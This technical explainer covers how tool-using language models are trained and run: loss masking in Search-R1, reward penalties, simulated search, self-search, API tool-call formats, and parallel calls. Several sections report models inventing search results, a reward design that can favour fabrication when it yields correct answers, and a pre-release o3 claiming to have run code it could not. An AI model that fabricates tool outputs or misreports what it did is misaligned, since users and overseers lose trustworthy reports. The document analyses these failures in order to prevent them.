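A Search-R1 rollout for the hockey question contains two short requests, an answer and two blocks of retrieved passages. The passages can easily be longer than everything the model wrote. Jin and colleagues therefore give each token $y_t$ an indicator $I(y_t)$, which is 1 if the model generated the token and 0 if it came from the search engine. Their main training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), then maximizes

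$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_t I(y_t)} \sum_{t:\,I(y_t)=1} \min\Big(r_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\Big)\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the probability that the updated model gives to token $y_t$, divided by its probability before the update. The advantage $A_t$ estimates how much better the rollout went after that token than expected. With $\epsilon$ set to 0.2, clipping stops the objective from increasing further once a token's probability has moved by more than 20% in the favored direction.

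The sum covers only the tokens with an indicator of 1. This is called loss masking. The passages stay in the context, so the model can learn to use them, but it isn't trained to write them.

The mask follows from the probability of an episode, which is a product of factors for the model and factors for the world. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log P = \sum_t \log p_M(a_t \mid h_t) + \sum_t \log p_W(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)$$

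Training changes the model's weights, and the search engine's replies to a given query don't depend on those weights. The second sum therefore contributes nothing to the gradient. Without the mask, the trainer adds a term for each observation that should not be there:

$$A\, \nabla \log p_M(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)$$

This term treats the passage as the model's own output. It trains the model to produce the passage itself after a good rollout and to avoid it after a bad one, even though the passage may be accurate. The update is largest for tokens to which the model assigned low probability, and retrieved passages are full of names and dates that it would not have predicted.

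Jin and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 with and without the mask. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference on seven sets of questions.

| Benchmark | 7B, masked | 7B, unmasked | 3B, masked | 3B, unmasked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 48.0 | 38.8 | 40.6 | 34.6 |
| TriviaQA | 63.8 | 56.7 | 58.7 | 48.4 |
| PopQA | 45.7 | 39.1 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
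| HotpotQA | 43.3 | 32.5 | 28.4 | 24.1 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 38.2 | 32.1 | 27.3 | 24.4 |
| MuSiQue | 19.6 | 10.8 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Bamboogle | 43.2 | 30.4 | 8.8 | 10.4 |
| Average | 43.1 | 34.3 | 30.3 | 26.2 |

The mask helped the larger model on every benchmark, by almost nine points on average. The smaller model gained about four points on average, though it did slightly better without the mask on MuSiQue and Bamboogle, where it got few answers right either way. The figures don't show how much results vary between training runs, but the larger model's gains are unlikely to be chance, given their size and consistency across all seven benchmarks.

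### What masking leaves unchanged

The comparison measures correct answers, and the harness stopped both versions at the closing tag, so the comparison doesn't show how often either model would write its own search results if generation continued past the tag.

Masking removes one likely cause of fabrication. Without it, every successful search would train the model to follow `</search>` with `<information>` and a passage. Masked training neither encourages nor discourages that continuation directly. The harness ends the turn at the closing tag and inserts the `<information>` tag itself, so the model makes no choice there that training could reward or penalize. The model's probabilities at that position can still change, because training on other tokens updates the same weights.

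For the same reason, the model does not learn to end its turn after a request. In Search-R1's rollouts, the text after `</search>` always comes from the harness and is never an end-of-turn token. Even a model that has learned to search very well this way therefore still needs the stop condition when it is deployed.

The mask should also depend on whether the model generated a token, not on which tags surround it. Suppose the model opens an information block without searching and writes the contents itself. By Jin and colleagues' definition, those tokens have an indicator of 1, so a penalty for the rollout makes them less likely. If the code instead masked everything between information tags, the penalty would apply only to the text around the invented passage.

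### When a correct guess earns full marks

Search-R1 gives a reward of 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise. It adds no reward for correct format, because its trained models already followed the format well. But a model that invents a passage naming Sergei Fedorov and then answers with his name earns the same reward as a model that searched and gave the same answer.

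A short calculation shows when this reward discourages fabrication. Suppose that, for a given question, a share $f$ of rollouts invent their results and earn an average reward of $q$, while the others search and earn $s$. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the other algorithm that Jin and colleagues tested, compares each rollout with the average for the same question. Ignoring a rescaling step, the average advantage of a fabricated rollout is

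$$q - \big[f q + (1-f)s\big] = (1-f)(q-s)$$

Suppose a fifth of the rollouts fabricate. If guessing leads to the right answer half the time and searching does 80% of the time, the average advantage of the fabricating rollouts is −0.24, and training makes fabrication less common. If the model knows the answer and is right whether or not it searches, the advantage is zero. If the search engine is poor and searching leads to the right answer only 30% of the time, while guesses are still right half the time, the advantage is +0.16, and training makes fabrication more common.

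*SSRL* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study of models that write their own search results, includes a case where the model matched the reference answer with an invented result but not with real ones. The question describes a footballer who changed clubs in an exchange deal and asks how many league goals he scored for the club he left. The model wrote a result saying that Daniel Sturridge moved from Manchester City to Liverpool in 2013, after scoring 76 league goals for City. Sturridge actually joined Liverpool from Chelsea, but 76 is the reference answer. With real search results in the context, the model answered 105. A reward based only on the answer would give the invented passage 1 and the real search 0.

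This model had already trained on the benchmark's questions, with its own most common answer to each as the label. It may have learned the answer 76 during that training and later written a passage to match.

### Penalties for inventing results or writing past the action

*R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in the reward. Its harness stops generation at the end of a query, as Search-R1's does, and its format rule also forbids the model to write documents without invoking retrieval. The rule therefore covers result blocks that the model opens without first writing a query, which the stop does not prevent.

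Training has two stages. The first uses 350 questions, and the reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. A rollout gets 0.5 for making at least one retrieval and 0.5 for following the format. The second stage uses 8,148 questions and drops the retrieval reward. A rollout now gets between 0 and 1 for its answer, depending on how many words the answer shares with the reference, and loses 2 for breaking the format.

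With this penalty, a rollout with invented documents can score at most −1 in the second stage, even if its answer is perfect, while an honest wrong answer scores 0. In the formula above, $q$ becomes $q - 2$, so the advantage of fabricating is negative however poor the search engine is. A small penalty would not guarantee this. Fan and colleagues' reward, for example, gives 0.9 to a correct answer in the wrong format and 0.1 to a wrong answer in the right format. If inventing documents were penalized that lightly, a rollout that did so and happened to answer correctly would still score far more than an honest wrong answer.

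The rule applies only to text that the checker recognizes as a document, so a model can put an invented finding in its reasoning, outside the document markers, without breaking the rule.

Training can also penalize anything the model writes after its action. *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein, 2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to play Snake and Frozen Lake, a game of crossing an icy grid without falling into a hole. Each turn should end with one move between action tags. Any text after the final closing action tag lowers the reward by 0.5, as does each missing, unnecessary or wrongly nested tag. Reaching the goal in Frozen Lake adds 1, so extra text on two turns cancels that reward.

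The two penalties complement each other. If a model writes a move, an invented picture of the board and a second move, nothing follows the final closing tag, but the turn should still lose points for the unnecessary second pair of action tags. The harness also takes the first move it finds, so a later move based on the invented board has no effect on the game.

This penalty trains the model to end its own turn. If the harness always stops generation at the closing tag, the model never writes extra text and so never learns to avoid it. Letting the model continue past the tag during training lets the penalty apply, but it wastes some tokens, and the harness must then keep the extra text out of the next turn's context.

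Training raised the model's average reward in Frozen Lake from −0.16 to 0.57, compared with 0.38 for a 72-billion-parameter model without this training. But the improvement can't be attributed to the rule about extra text, because Dilkes and colleagues trained for good moves and good format together, and their ablation study varied how they selected training episodes, not the penalties.

### Training a model to predict observations

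Masking treats observations as text for the model to read. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ENVRL*, also train the model to predict them, on the theory that a model that knows what an action will do should choose better actions. They add two losses to ordinary reinforcement learning:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} - \lambda_{\text{SP}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\big] - \lambda_{\text{ID}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(a_t \mid s_t, s_{t+1})\big]$$

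Here $s_t$ is the observation at step $t$. The first added loss, state prediction, trains the model to predict the next observation from the current one and the action. The second, inverse dynamics, trains it to infer the action that led from one observation to the next. The weights on both losses start at 0.2 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and fall smoothly to zero by the end of training.

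With GRPO, this raised the smaller model's success rate from 72.8% to 77.4% on ALFWorld, the text game about household tasks, and from 56.8% to 67.0% on WebShop, a simulated online store. Results varied by almost four points between training runs, so the WebShop gain is more convincing.

State prediction mattered most in ALFWorld, where removing it cut success to 71.9%, slightly below ordinary reinforcement learning. In WebShop, success fell by only one point. Wang and colleagues attribute this difference to ALFWorld's logical rules, which make the result of an action predictable by careful reasoning. Starting with a weight of 0.4 on state prediction removed almost all of the benefit, and a weight that never declined gave 74.2% and 62.8%.

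Training on observations did harm in Search-R1, but EnvRL weights the observations differently and uses different tasks. Without a mask, Search-R1 weights an observation by the advantage, which is negative after a bad rollout. In EnvRL, the weight is always positive, so the observations only ever train the model to predict what really happened, and the effect fades as training goes on. A game's reply to "open the drawer" also follows from the game's rules, whereas a model can't work out a Wikipedia passage from a query unless it has already learned the facts.

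Like other training on tool output, this practice could make fabrications more fluent without making them more frequent. The prediction examples contain a single step instead of the full history, so they don't quite resemble an episode in which the model has just acted. Wang and colleagues measure success and efficiency, which don't show what the model would write if nothing stopped it.

### A second model in place of the search engine

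*ZeroSearch* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training a search agent for 12 hours, with about 64,000 queries, costs $586.70 in fees for Google results. It replaces Google during training with a second language model, which costs $70.80 to run at its largest size.

This simulator is trained on real queries and search results, after a language model judges whether each document contains enough information to answer its query. The simulator learns to write either useful or noisy documents depending on a word in its prompt, which also contains the user's question and the correct answer.

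As training goes on, the simulator produces noisy documents more often. At step $i$ of $m$, the probability is

$$p_{\text{start}} + (p_{\text{end}} - p_{\text{start}})\,\frac{4^{\,i/m}-1}{3}$$

where $p_{\text{start}}$ and $p_{\text{end}}$ are the probabilities at the beginning and end of training. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the probability rises from 0 to 75%, but it is only 25% at the halfway point. The model can therefore learn the search format with good results before it has to cope with bad ones. For a 3-billion-parameter model, this schedule gave an average score of 34.5%, compared with 32.6% when half the documents were noisy throughout.

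In the tests, every model used real Google results. These are the average scores of the 3-billion-parameter model after training with different sources of documents:

| Source of documents in training | Average score |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 8.8% |
| Fine-tuned 3B simulator | 30.5% |
| 14B simulator with a prompt only | 31.5% |
| Google | 32.8% |
| Fine-tuned 7B simulator | 33.5% |
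| Fine-tuned 14B simulator | 34.5% |

Models trained with the best simulators performed slightly better than those trained with Google. The differences are small and could partly reflect chance, but training on simulated results clearly did not prevent the models from learning to use a real search engine.

Unlike a fabricated passage, a simulated one can contain information that the model in training lacks, because the simulator's prompt includes the correct answer. The model is therefore right to treat a useful document as evidence, although details other than the answer may be wrong. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a useful document correctly puts Tom Dumoulin second in the 2018 Tour de France but puts Geraint Thomas, who won the race, third.

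Sun and colleagues mask the simulator's documents, which keeps the model from learning to write such mistakes itself. In their test on a Llama model, masking raised the average score from 34.5% to 36.1%, a much smaller gain than Jin and colleagues found.

### Models that write their own search results

Fan and colleagues don't use a second model. They instruct the model that after a query it "should return the top searched results" itself, between information tags. The model writes its queries, the results and the answer in a single generation, without a search engine. It must follow every search with an information block to earn the format reward, so it is rewarded for inventing documents, for which R1-Searcher subtracts 2.

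The table compares the average scores with those of the better Search-R1 and ZeroSearch variant for each model. Those variants used Google in the tests, while the self-searching models used only their stored knowledge.

| Model | Self-search | Search-R1 | ZeroSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35.2% | 32.6% | 34.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.1% | 40.4% | 41.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26.0% | 30.9% | 33.3% |
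| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.2% | 36.2% | 37.7% |

Self-search did better with both Llama models and much worse with both Qwen models. Writing an invented passage can help a model recall a fact that it would miss in a direct answer, so the Llama results don't mean that the passage contains new information. Many of these questions concern facts from Wikipedia that the models probably saw in training. On 200 questions from SimpleQA, a harder test of factual knowledge, self-search scored between 2.7% and 7.0%, while the same models with real search scored between 35% and 51%.

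The model's main difficulty is telling its good passages from its bad ones. Before any of this training, Fan and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B answer each question in the Bamboogle benchmark 1,024 times. At least one answer was right for 87.2% of the questions. But in their tests across several models, choosing the most common answer became only slightly more accurate as the number of attempts grew.

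The same model can invent different results for the same question. Asked for the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*, Qwen3-32B wrote results naming Andrzej Munk as the director and Elżbieta Munk as his mother. It named Andrzej Wajda and Jadwiga Wajda when its extended reasoning was switched off. The correct answer is Małgorzata Braunek.

Fan and colleagues then replaced the self-written results with real ones. With up to three real searches, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 30.2% to 47.9% and Llama-3.2-3B's from 35.2% to 41.9%, but Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 43.1% to 35.5%. They suggest that Llama-3.1-8B has trouble using outside information because real results differ from the ones it wrote in training.

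They also tested loss masking, although here the model wrote every token, so the argument about the search engine's factor doesn't apply. Masking the information blocks still improved the results, and the model searched more often. But when they trained on the most common answer instead of the reference answer, three of the four models did better without the mask. The case for masking is much stronger when the text comes from a tool.

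The format reward also helped, whereas Search-R1 and ZeroSearch omitted one as unnecessary. The harness probably explains the difference. In Search-R1, a malformed request returns no passages and uses up an action, so the answer reward already favors correct formatting. In self-search, no harness reads the requests, so a malformed one has no such consequence.

### Simulation and fabrication

The same text can be a legitimate simulation in one system and a fabrication in another, depending on who writes it, whether anyone mistakes it for a tool's output, and whether the real tool is back in place when people rely on the answers.

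| System | Who writes the results in training | Who writes them in use |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | Search engine | Search engine |
| EnvRL | Environment, with the model predicting them as an exercise | Environment |
| ZeroSearch | A second model that has the correct answer | Google |
| SSRL | The model itself | The model itself, or Google if the developer restores real search |
| Tool-using agent whose stop fails | Depends on the training method | The model itself, in place of the tool |

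ZeroSearch's simulator does not mislead users, because it exists only during training. Self-search needs more care, since the model can go on writing its own results after training. Fan and colleagues disclose this, and their prompt tells the model that it has to supply the results, but a user who saw only the transcript could easily be misled. In one example, the model is asked who plays the mouse in *Alice in Wonderland*. It writes a result that begins "According to Wikipedia" and also cites IMDb, then decides to verify the answer and writes a second result citing the same two sites. The answer, Barbara Windsor, matches the reference, but the model consulted neither site. If a product presented these as web search results, they would be fabrications.

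Labels showing where each result came from matter more when real search results are mixed with ones the model wrote. Fan and colleagues tested a method that always uses a real search engine for the first query. For later queries, it searches only when the model's next-token probabilities suggest growing uncertainty, and otherwise uses a result the model writes itself. This cut searches by 20% to 42%. Average scores changed little for three of the models, while Qwen2.5-7B lost 3.4 points. Both kinds of result use the same information tags. A separate tag for recalled text, such as `<recall>`, would let users and checking software see which passages came from a search.

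Restoring the real tool also makes the stop condition essential. Training rewarded the self-search model for following every `</search>` with an information block of its own, so it will almost certainly write one if the harness misses the closing tag. The invented block will have exactly the format that the harness uses for real results.

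## Tool-calling interfaces and several calls in one turn

Developers who use a model through a commercial service rarely set a stop string for tool calls. The provider has trained the model to end its turn after a call, and the provider's software detects the end of the turn and signals to the harness that a tool call is waiting.

### How a service reports a call

Suppose the hockey question goes to Anthropic's model Claude, along with a description of a search tool. The service returns the model's request as a block of structured data containing the tool's name, its arguments and an ID for the call. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* explains that each response also has a `stop_reason` field, which gives the reason generation ended. The value is `tool_use` if the model has called a tool that the developer has to run. The harness runs the search and puts the result in a `tool_result`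 block with the same ID. The service doesn't carry the conversation over between requests, so the harness sends the whole history each time.

Other values mean that the harness should not treat the response as finished. `max_tokens` means that generation reached the length limit, perhaps partway through a call, and the harness should repeat the request with a higher limit. One of Anthropic's code samples skips this check. It runs tools if the value is `tool_use` and returns everything else as the final response, so a call cut off by the limit would reach the user as an answer.

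The service also checks the history it receives and returns an error if the result for a call is missing or other text comes before it. This enforces one condition of the stopping loop, that a result must follow each call before the model writes anything else. The service can't verify that the result is genuine, because it accepts whatever text the harness puts in the block.

Separate block types also distinguish model text from tool results in the developer's records. If Claude invented a search result in ordinary prose, it would arrive in a text block, and a program looking for tool results would ignore it, although it would still be in the model's input on the next turn.

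Anthropic runs some tools itself, including web search. For these tools, its service acts as the harness and runs up to ten rounds per request by default. If it reaches that limit, it returns `pause_turn`, and the developer sends the response back unchanged so that the model can continue.

In one turn, the model can call both tools that the developer runs and tools that the service runs, such as a search. The service then waits for the developer's results, adds them to the unfinished turn, and runs its own tool before the model continues. If the developer adds a comment after the results, the request fails, because the comment would end the model's turn while the search was still pending.

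OpenAI's newer interface, the Responses API, works in much the same way. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes a `function_call` item with a `call_id`, for which the harness returns the result in a `function_call_output` item with the same ID.

### The tokens underneath

OpenAI's open-weight models, gpt-oss, show how such an interface can work at the level of tokens. They use a message format called Harmony, which OpenAI designed to mimic its Responses API and described in a guide published on August 5, 2025. The model labels each message with a channel: one for reasoning, one for tool calls and one for the answer to the user. Modal, a cloud computing company, lists the format's special tokens, including one that marks a tool call and another that marks the final answer. The server can therefore tell from the last token which of the two it has received.

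A tool's reply is a separate message whose author has the role "tool". In the sample code in *OpenAI harmony 响应格式*, a Chinese translation of the guide, a named function sends a weather report to the assistant. The model has learned a format in which another participant writes that message, whereas the ReAct prompts listed the observation among the lines the model should write.

This training helps only if the server reproduces the format exactly. The prompt for Kimi K2, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, should end with special tokens that open the assistant's turn. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a bug in which the server left these tokens out. The model then often failed to produce a tool call because nothing in the context marked the start of its turn.

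Some models, such as Gemma 3, do not reliably offer a built-in tool format. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) used the built-in formats of five open models but had to write their own prompt for Gemma 3. Gurram's comparison of two interfaces for Qwen2.5-14B suggests that a built-in format can make a large difference.

### What the developer can still control

| Interface | How results return | Custom stop strings | Limit of one call per turn |
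|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Messages | `tool_result` block with the call's ID | Yes | Yes, with `disable_parallel_tool_use` |
| OpenAI Responses | `function_call_output` item with the call's ID | No | Yes, with `parallel_tool_calls` set to false |
| OpenAI Chat Completions (older) | Message with the role "tool" and the call's ID | Yes, on models that support them | Yes, with the same setting |
| Open-weight model on the developer's own server | Message with the role "tool" | Yes, and stop tokens too | By stopping at the end of the first call |

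OpenAI's help page lists the `stop` setting only under Chat Completions. Its absence from the Responses API matters more now than it did at first, because two recent OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, accept tools only through Responses. Developers who use tools with these models have to rely on the model and the service to end the turn.

For ordinary tool calls, relying on the provider to stop generation is probably better than setting a custom stop string. The provider can match a dedicated token, which avoids the problems with split tags, and a custom stop string could cut a structured call in half. However, without a custom stop string, the developer has no backup if the model fails to emit the token.

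### When the model does not end its turn

In May 2025, users of the Responses API began receiving the same answer several times in one response. One user of GPT-4.1 mini got between 2 and 19 copies. Three requests in a row took 20 to 50 seconds, compared with 7 to 9 seconds with GPT-4.1 nano. In the forum thread *How to prevent the API returning multiple outputs?*, OpenAI staff confirmed the duplication and announced a fix. When the reports continued, they described the duplication as an apparent problem with the model's behavior.

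Users suspected that the model was not emitting the token that ends a message, though OpenAI did not confirm this. Setting `parallel_tool_calls` to false made no difference because the extra items were messages, not calls. With no stop string available, one user set a low limit on output length and kept only the first copy. A model that keeps generating after an answer could also do so after a tool call, though repeated answers are not invented tool results.

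Olmo 3.1, an open-weight model from the Allen Institute for AI, did keep generating text after tool calls. *Tool call "auto" not stopping properly*, a December 2025 report, includes a 2,144-token response that ends in a short search request. The server gave `tool_calls` as the stop reason, as it would for a normal call. The remedy was to make the closing tag of the model's function-call block a stop token, the same safeguard Search-R1 uses.

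Claude sometimes makes the opposite error and ends its turn right after a tool result without writing anything. Anthropic traces this partly to harnesses that add a line of user text after every tool result. Claude follows the pattern in the history and ends its turn where the user's text usually appears. So the probability of the end-of-turn token depends on examples in the context, even in a model trained extensively on the format.

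A model can also write a proper call in the wrong place. According to *reasoning*, a fix that jatseng-ai proposed for vLLM, GLM-5.1 puts some calls inside its reasoning once the prompt exceeds about 8,000 tokens. The server treats the call as part of the reasoning and reports an ordinary stop, so the harness treats the model as finished. In *Harmony Response Format sometimes outputted when using gpt-oss-120b as an Agent*, a developer describes an agent that handles a few calls correctly but, on questions that need five or more, eventually produces a raw call that the software takes for the final answer. In both cases generation stops, but the tool does not run.

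### Five searches, one by one and together

The one-action rule makes the user wait while calls run one after another. Suppose a user asks which of five named hockey players scored the most goals in the National Hockey League. The model needs five searches, and none depends on another.

Let the searches take 0.8, 1.1, 0.9, 2.4 and 1.3 seconds, or 6.5 seconds in all. The model takes 1.5 seconds to write a single request in its own turn, 3.5 seconds to write all five in one turn, and 2 seconds to write the answer. These timings are invented but plausible. If $g_i$ is the time to write request $i$ and $\ell_i$ is the time its search takes, then one by one the user waits

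$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} (g_i + \ell_i) + g_{\text{answer}} = 7.5 + 6.5 + 2 = 16.0 \text{ seconds}$$

If the model writes all five requests in one turn and the harness runs them at the same time, only the slowest search counts:

$$g_{\text{batch}} + \max_i \ell_i + g_{\text{answer}} = 3.5 + 2.4 + 2 = 7.9 \text{ seconds}$$

The batch halves the wait. Of the 8.1 seconds saved, 4.1 come from running the searches together and 4.0 from starting fewer turns.

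Batching calls also reduces the amount of text the model has to process. Suppose the instructions and question take 2,000 tokens and each result takes 500. If the model makes five calls one at a time, it reads the context six times, for a total of 19,500 tokens, not counting its own requests. If it makes them all in one turn, it reads the context twice, for a total of 6,500. Providers usually charge less for text they have recently processed, so the difference in price is smaller than the difference in tokens.

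A model that batches its searches chooses all of them before it sees any result, so it can't stop once it has enough information, as it could if it made one call at a time. Wu and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b run a web search for each of 500 questions. Among the 150 that it already answered accurately from memory, its accuracy score fell in 32% of cases, so unnecessary searches can reduce accuracy as well as waste time.

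### Why a batch can keep the guarantee

The stopping loop guarantees that every result block comes from the harness and follows its call. A batch of calls requires only small changes. The turn must end after the last call, the model must write no result block between calls, and the harness must insert a result for each call before the model generates another token.

If the calls $c_1, \dots, c_k$ make up a turn's action and don't affect one another, their contribution to the probability of the episode is

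$$p_M(c_1, \dots, c_k \mid h_t)\; \prod_{i=1}^{k} p_W(o_i \mid h_t, c_i)$$

When a model makes several calls in one turn, it writes all its requests before seeing any results, then reads the results together. Every observation still comes from outside the model.

Allowing several calls in one turn makes it difficult to decide where the turn ends. Stopping at `</search>`, as Search-R1 does, would cut off a batch after the first call. Olmo's format avoids this by enclosing all the calls of a turn in one outer pair of tags, so generation can stop at the outer closing tag.

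In Harmony, the format gpt-oss uses, each call ends with a special token. In 2025, users reported that gpt-oss could write invented content after a tool call. A change to the model's published settings apparently made generation end at that token, which prevented the invented text but also prevented a second call. In *Parallel Tool Calling not working in latest commit*, a discussion from October 2025, users found that gpt-oss-120b returned only one call when a question needed several, and that reverting to an earlier version of the settings restored the rest.

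The harness also has to make clear which result belongs to which call. The IDs do this for software but may not help the model. In the forum thread about repeated outputs, one user described a model that called a dice tool twice and reported that two six-sided dice had added up to 20. The user suspected that the model received the results only as an ordered list. This is a single anecdote, but a harness can easily reduce the risk by repeating each query at the top of its result.

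### A dependent call forces a guess

The original hockey question does not suit a batch. The second search has to name a player, and the model learns the name from the first. If it writes both requests in one turn, it has to choose the second query without the first result:

$$c_2 \sim p_M(\,\cdot \mid h_t, c_1) \qquad\text{instead of}\qquad c_2 \sim p_M(\,\cdot \mid h_t, c_1, o_1)$$

The batch might then look like this:

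```
<search> players represented by agent Mike Barnett </search>
<search> Pavel Bure general manager CSKA Moscow </search>
```

Both searches run and return real results, so the stop has worked, but the model guessed the argument of the second call, "Pavel Bure". With the probabilities from the earlier toy example, even its best guess would be wrong half the time.

A wrong guess in a search query usually wastes only that query, because the results are clearly about Bure. Guessing an identifier, such as the chemistry agent's compound number, is more dangerous because the result may not reveal the mistake. If the second call issues a refund or deletes a file, a wrong guess could do damage that no later result can undo.

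Some models are more likely to guess than others. Anthropic's 2025 guide *Choosing a model* warns that its small Haiku models "may infer missing parameters". OpenAI's strict mode, which forces every call to match its declared format, can also make guessing more likely because it requires a value in every field. Developers can reduce this risk by allowing "null" as a value, so that the model can leave a field empty.

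A limit of one call per turn removes the problem, but it also slows down the five independent searches. A developer might therefore allow batches of searches and apply the limit only to tools whose arguments come from other tools. If calls always occur in the same order, OpenAI suggests combining them into one function and letting ordinary code pass the value along.

### Several medical tools per turn

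Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tool Failures*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to read chest X-rays using six diagnostic programs. The model may write up to M calls in a turn, and the environment runs them in parallel and inserts all the replies before the next turn. In training, M was 6 and an episode had at most four turns.

Batches suit this task because every program receives the same image and question, so no call depends on another's result. Making six calls per turn also lets the model run all the programs at once and compare their results, whereas with one call per turn it could run only three before having to answer in its fourth turn.

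Gan and colleagues mask the tool replies in training, as Search-R1 does, and their main reward adds some protection against invented ones. If the model gives a probability $\hat{p}$ for a disease and the correct label $y$ is 0 or 1, the reward is

$$1 - (\hat{p} - y)^2$$

but only if the episode contains at least one valid tool reply. Otherwise it is zero. A model that invents all its readings therefore earns nothing from this term, however accurate its diagnosis. A model that consults one program and makes up the readings of the other five would still receive the full amount.

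Across seven test datasets, average accuracy rose by 7.5%, and the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, rose by 6.8%. These gains come from the whole method, including rewards for overruling a mistaken majority of the tools. Gan and colleagues did not compare batches of calls with single calls.

### Code that passes results between tools

A program can make dependent calls without guessing the unknown value if it uses a variable in its place. In *HyperTool* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the model's action is a block of code that can call any of the available tools. The harness runs the block and returns one observation, the value the code stored as `result`.

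One task is to find a café in Singapore where the driving time from one building is as close as possible to the walking time from another. With ordinary calls, the model looks up both buildings, searches for cafés, requests two tables of travel times and compares them, then repeats the last steps for a wider set of cafés. A code block can request both tables, subtract the times and sort the cafés by the difference. The model receives only the sorted list, in which the best match is a café 1,812 seconds away by car and 1,654 on foot.

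Du and colleagues trained two versions of each model on the same tasks, one to make single calls in the ReAct style and one to write code blocks. On MCP-Universe, a benchmark with real tool servers, the results were:

| | Single calls | Code blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 8B model | 20.9% | 33.3% |
| Accuracy, 32B model | 24.2% | 35.3% |
| Tools run per task, 8B model | 26.9 | 47.6 |
| Turns per task, 8B model | 28.8 | 21.8 |
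| Tokens per task, 8B model | 955,000 | 816,000 |

The average combines very different changes in token use across tasks. In financial analysis, code blocks cut use from 916,000 to 199,000 tokens, but in web search it rose from 861,000 to 1,379,000. Du and colleagues attribute the rise to deeper exploration. Accuracy on web search was nearly the same with both methods, 16% and 18%, so the extra exploration seems to have brought little benefit.

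When the code in a block takes its values from tools, the model can't invent them, because it writes the entire block before any of it runs and the variables receive whatever the tools return. But a model could also type a made-up travel time into the code and assign it to `result`. The harness would then run the block and return the invented number as an observation. The prompt requires `result` to hold data from actual tool calls, but the model could ignore that instruction. The harness could log which tools ran inside each block, which would at least expose a block that called none.

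Code also works only if it can extract the needed value without understanding the text. It can read a travel time from a known field of a table, but finding the name of the player who later ran CSKA Moscow in a passage of prose requires understanding the passage. Du and colleagues therefore tell the model to make calls one at a time when the next step depends on the meaning of a result.

With code blocks, which hide the intermediate results, the model answered too early in 54.9% of failures, up from 29.8% with single calls. There were fewer failures overall, but this doesn't account for the increase. If the figures describe the two trained 8B models and each failed run has one cause, early answers rose from about 24% of all tasks to about 37%. Du and colleagues suggest that a compact final result can make the model overconfident, so that it skips a necessary check. Mistakes in the code, such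 as a wrong sorting rule, are also harder to notice when only the output is visible.

### Calls that run while the model writes

A harness can save more time by starting a tool before the turn ends. OpenAI's streaming mode signals when each call's arguments are complete, so the harness could start the first of the five searches while the model is still writing the second. If each request takes 0.7 seconds to write, the last search finishes 5.2 seconds after the start instead of 5.9, and the user waits 7.2 seconds in total. The guarantee holds because the harness withholds the results until the turn ends.

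Asynchronous calls let the model continue with other work before the result arrives. The harness inserts a note that the call is pending and adds the real result later as a separate message. If a search takes six seconds and the model has four seconds of unrelated writing to do, both finish in six seconds instead of ten.

Asynchronous calls let the model keep writing before a result arrives, so stopping at the closing tag no longer prevents it from referring to a pending result as though it had already seen it. The harness can still stop generation if the model opens a result block, and it can refuse a final answer while any call is pending. But it can't easily detect a sentence that assumes what a pending search will find. Asynchronous calls are therefore safest when the remaining work clearly doesn't depend on the result.

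In speculative execution, the harness predicts the next call and runs it before the model writes it. If the model then writes the same call, the result is ready or nearly ready; if not, the harness discards it. If a search call takes 1.5 seconds to write and 2.4 seconds to run, a correct prediction cuts the total from 3.9 seconds to 2.4, and the average is 3.0 seconds when 60% of predictions are correct. The model never sees a result for a call it didn't make, so the guarantee still holds. The method suits searches and other tools that only read information, because the harness can't undo actions such as sending an email.

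A bolder version predicts the tool's result and lets the model continue from the prediction while the real tool runs. The prediction is a fabricated observation that the harness creates on purpose. This is acceptable only if the harness compares the prediction with the real result and, if they differ in any way that matters, deletes everything the model wrote after the prediction. Until then, the harness must not show the user any of this text or act on it.

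## Fabrication that remains when the stop works

A stop condition acts only when the model writes a request or opens a result block. In the hockey example, the model could skip both and write `<answer> My search shows that Pavel Bure ran the club </answer>`. Generation ends correctly at the closing answer tag, but the user gets a report of a search that never happened. A model can also make a real call and then invent information the tool didn't return, or misreport what it did return.

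### Reporting a result without a call

Transluce, an AI research organization, found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 claimed to have run code, sometimes on its own laptop, when it had no tool for running code (Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating truthfulness in a prerelease o3 model*). A stop condition can't prevent this because such a turn contains no tool call, and so no closing tag to stop at.

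Reasoning models such as o3 learn, usually through reinforcement learning, to write out long chains of thought before they answer. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested whether this training makes models more likely to act as though they had tools they lack. They prepared requests for 296 tools and left out the necessary tool each time. In one test, the user asks for the tool by name and the prompt includes no tools. In the other, the user describes a task, such as checking the weather, and the prompt includes only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator. In both tests, the model should say that it can't do the task.

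The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model failed to do so before and after reinforcement learning on tool tasks.

| Version of the model | Failures with no tool | Failures with an irrelevant tool | Reward on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools without reasoning first | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
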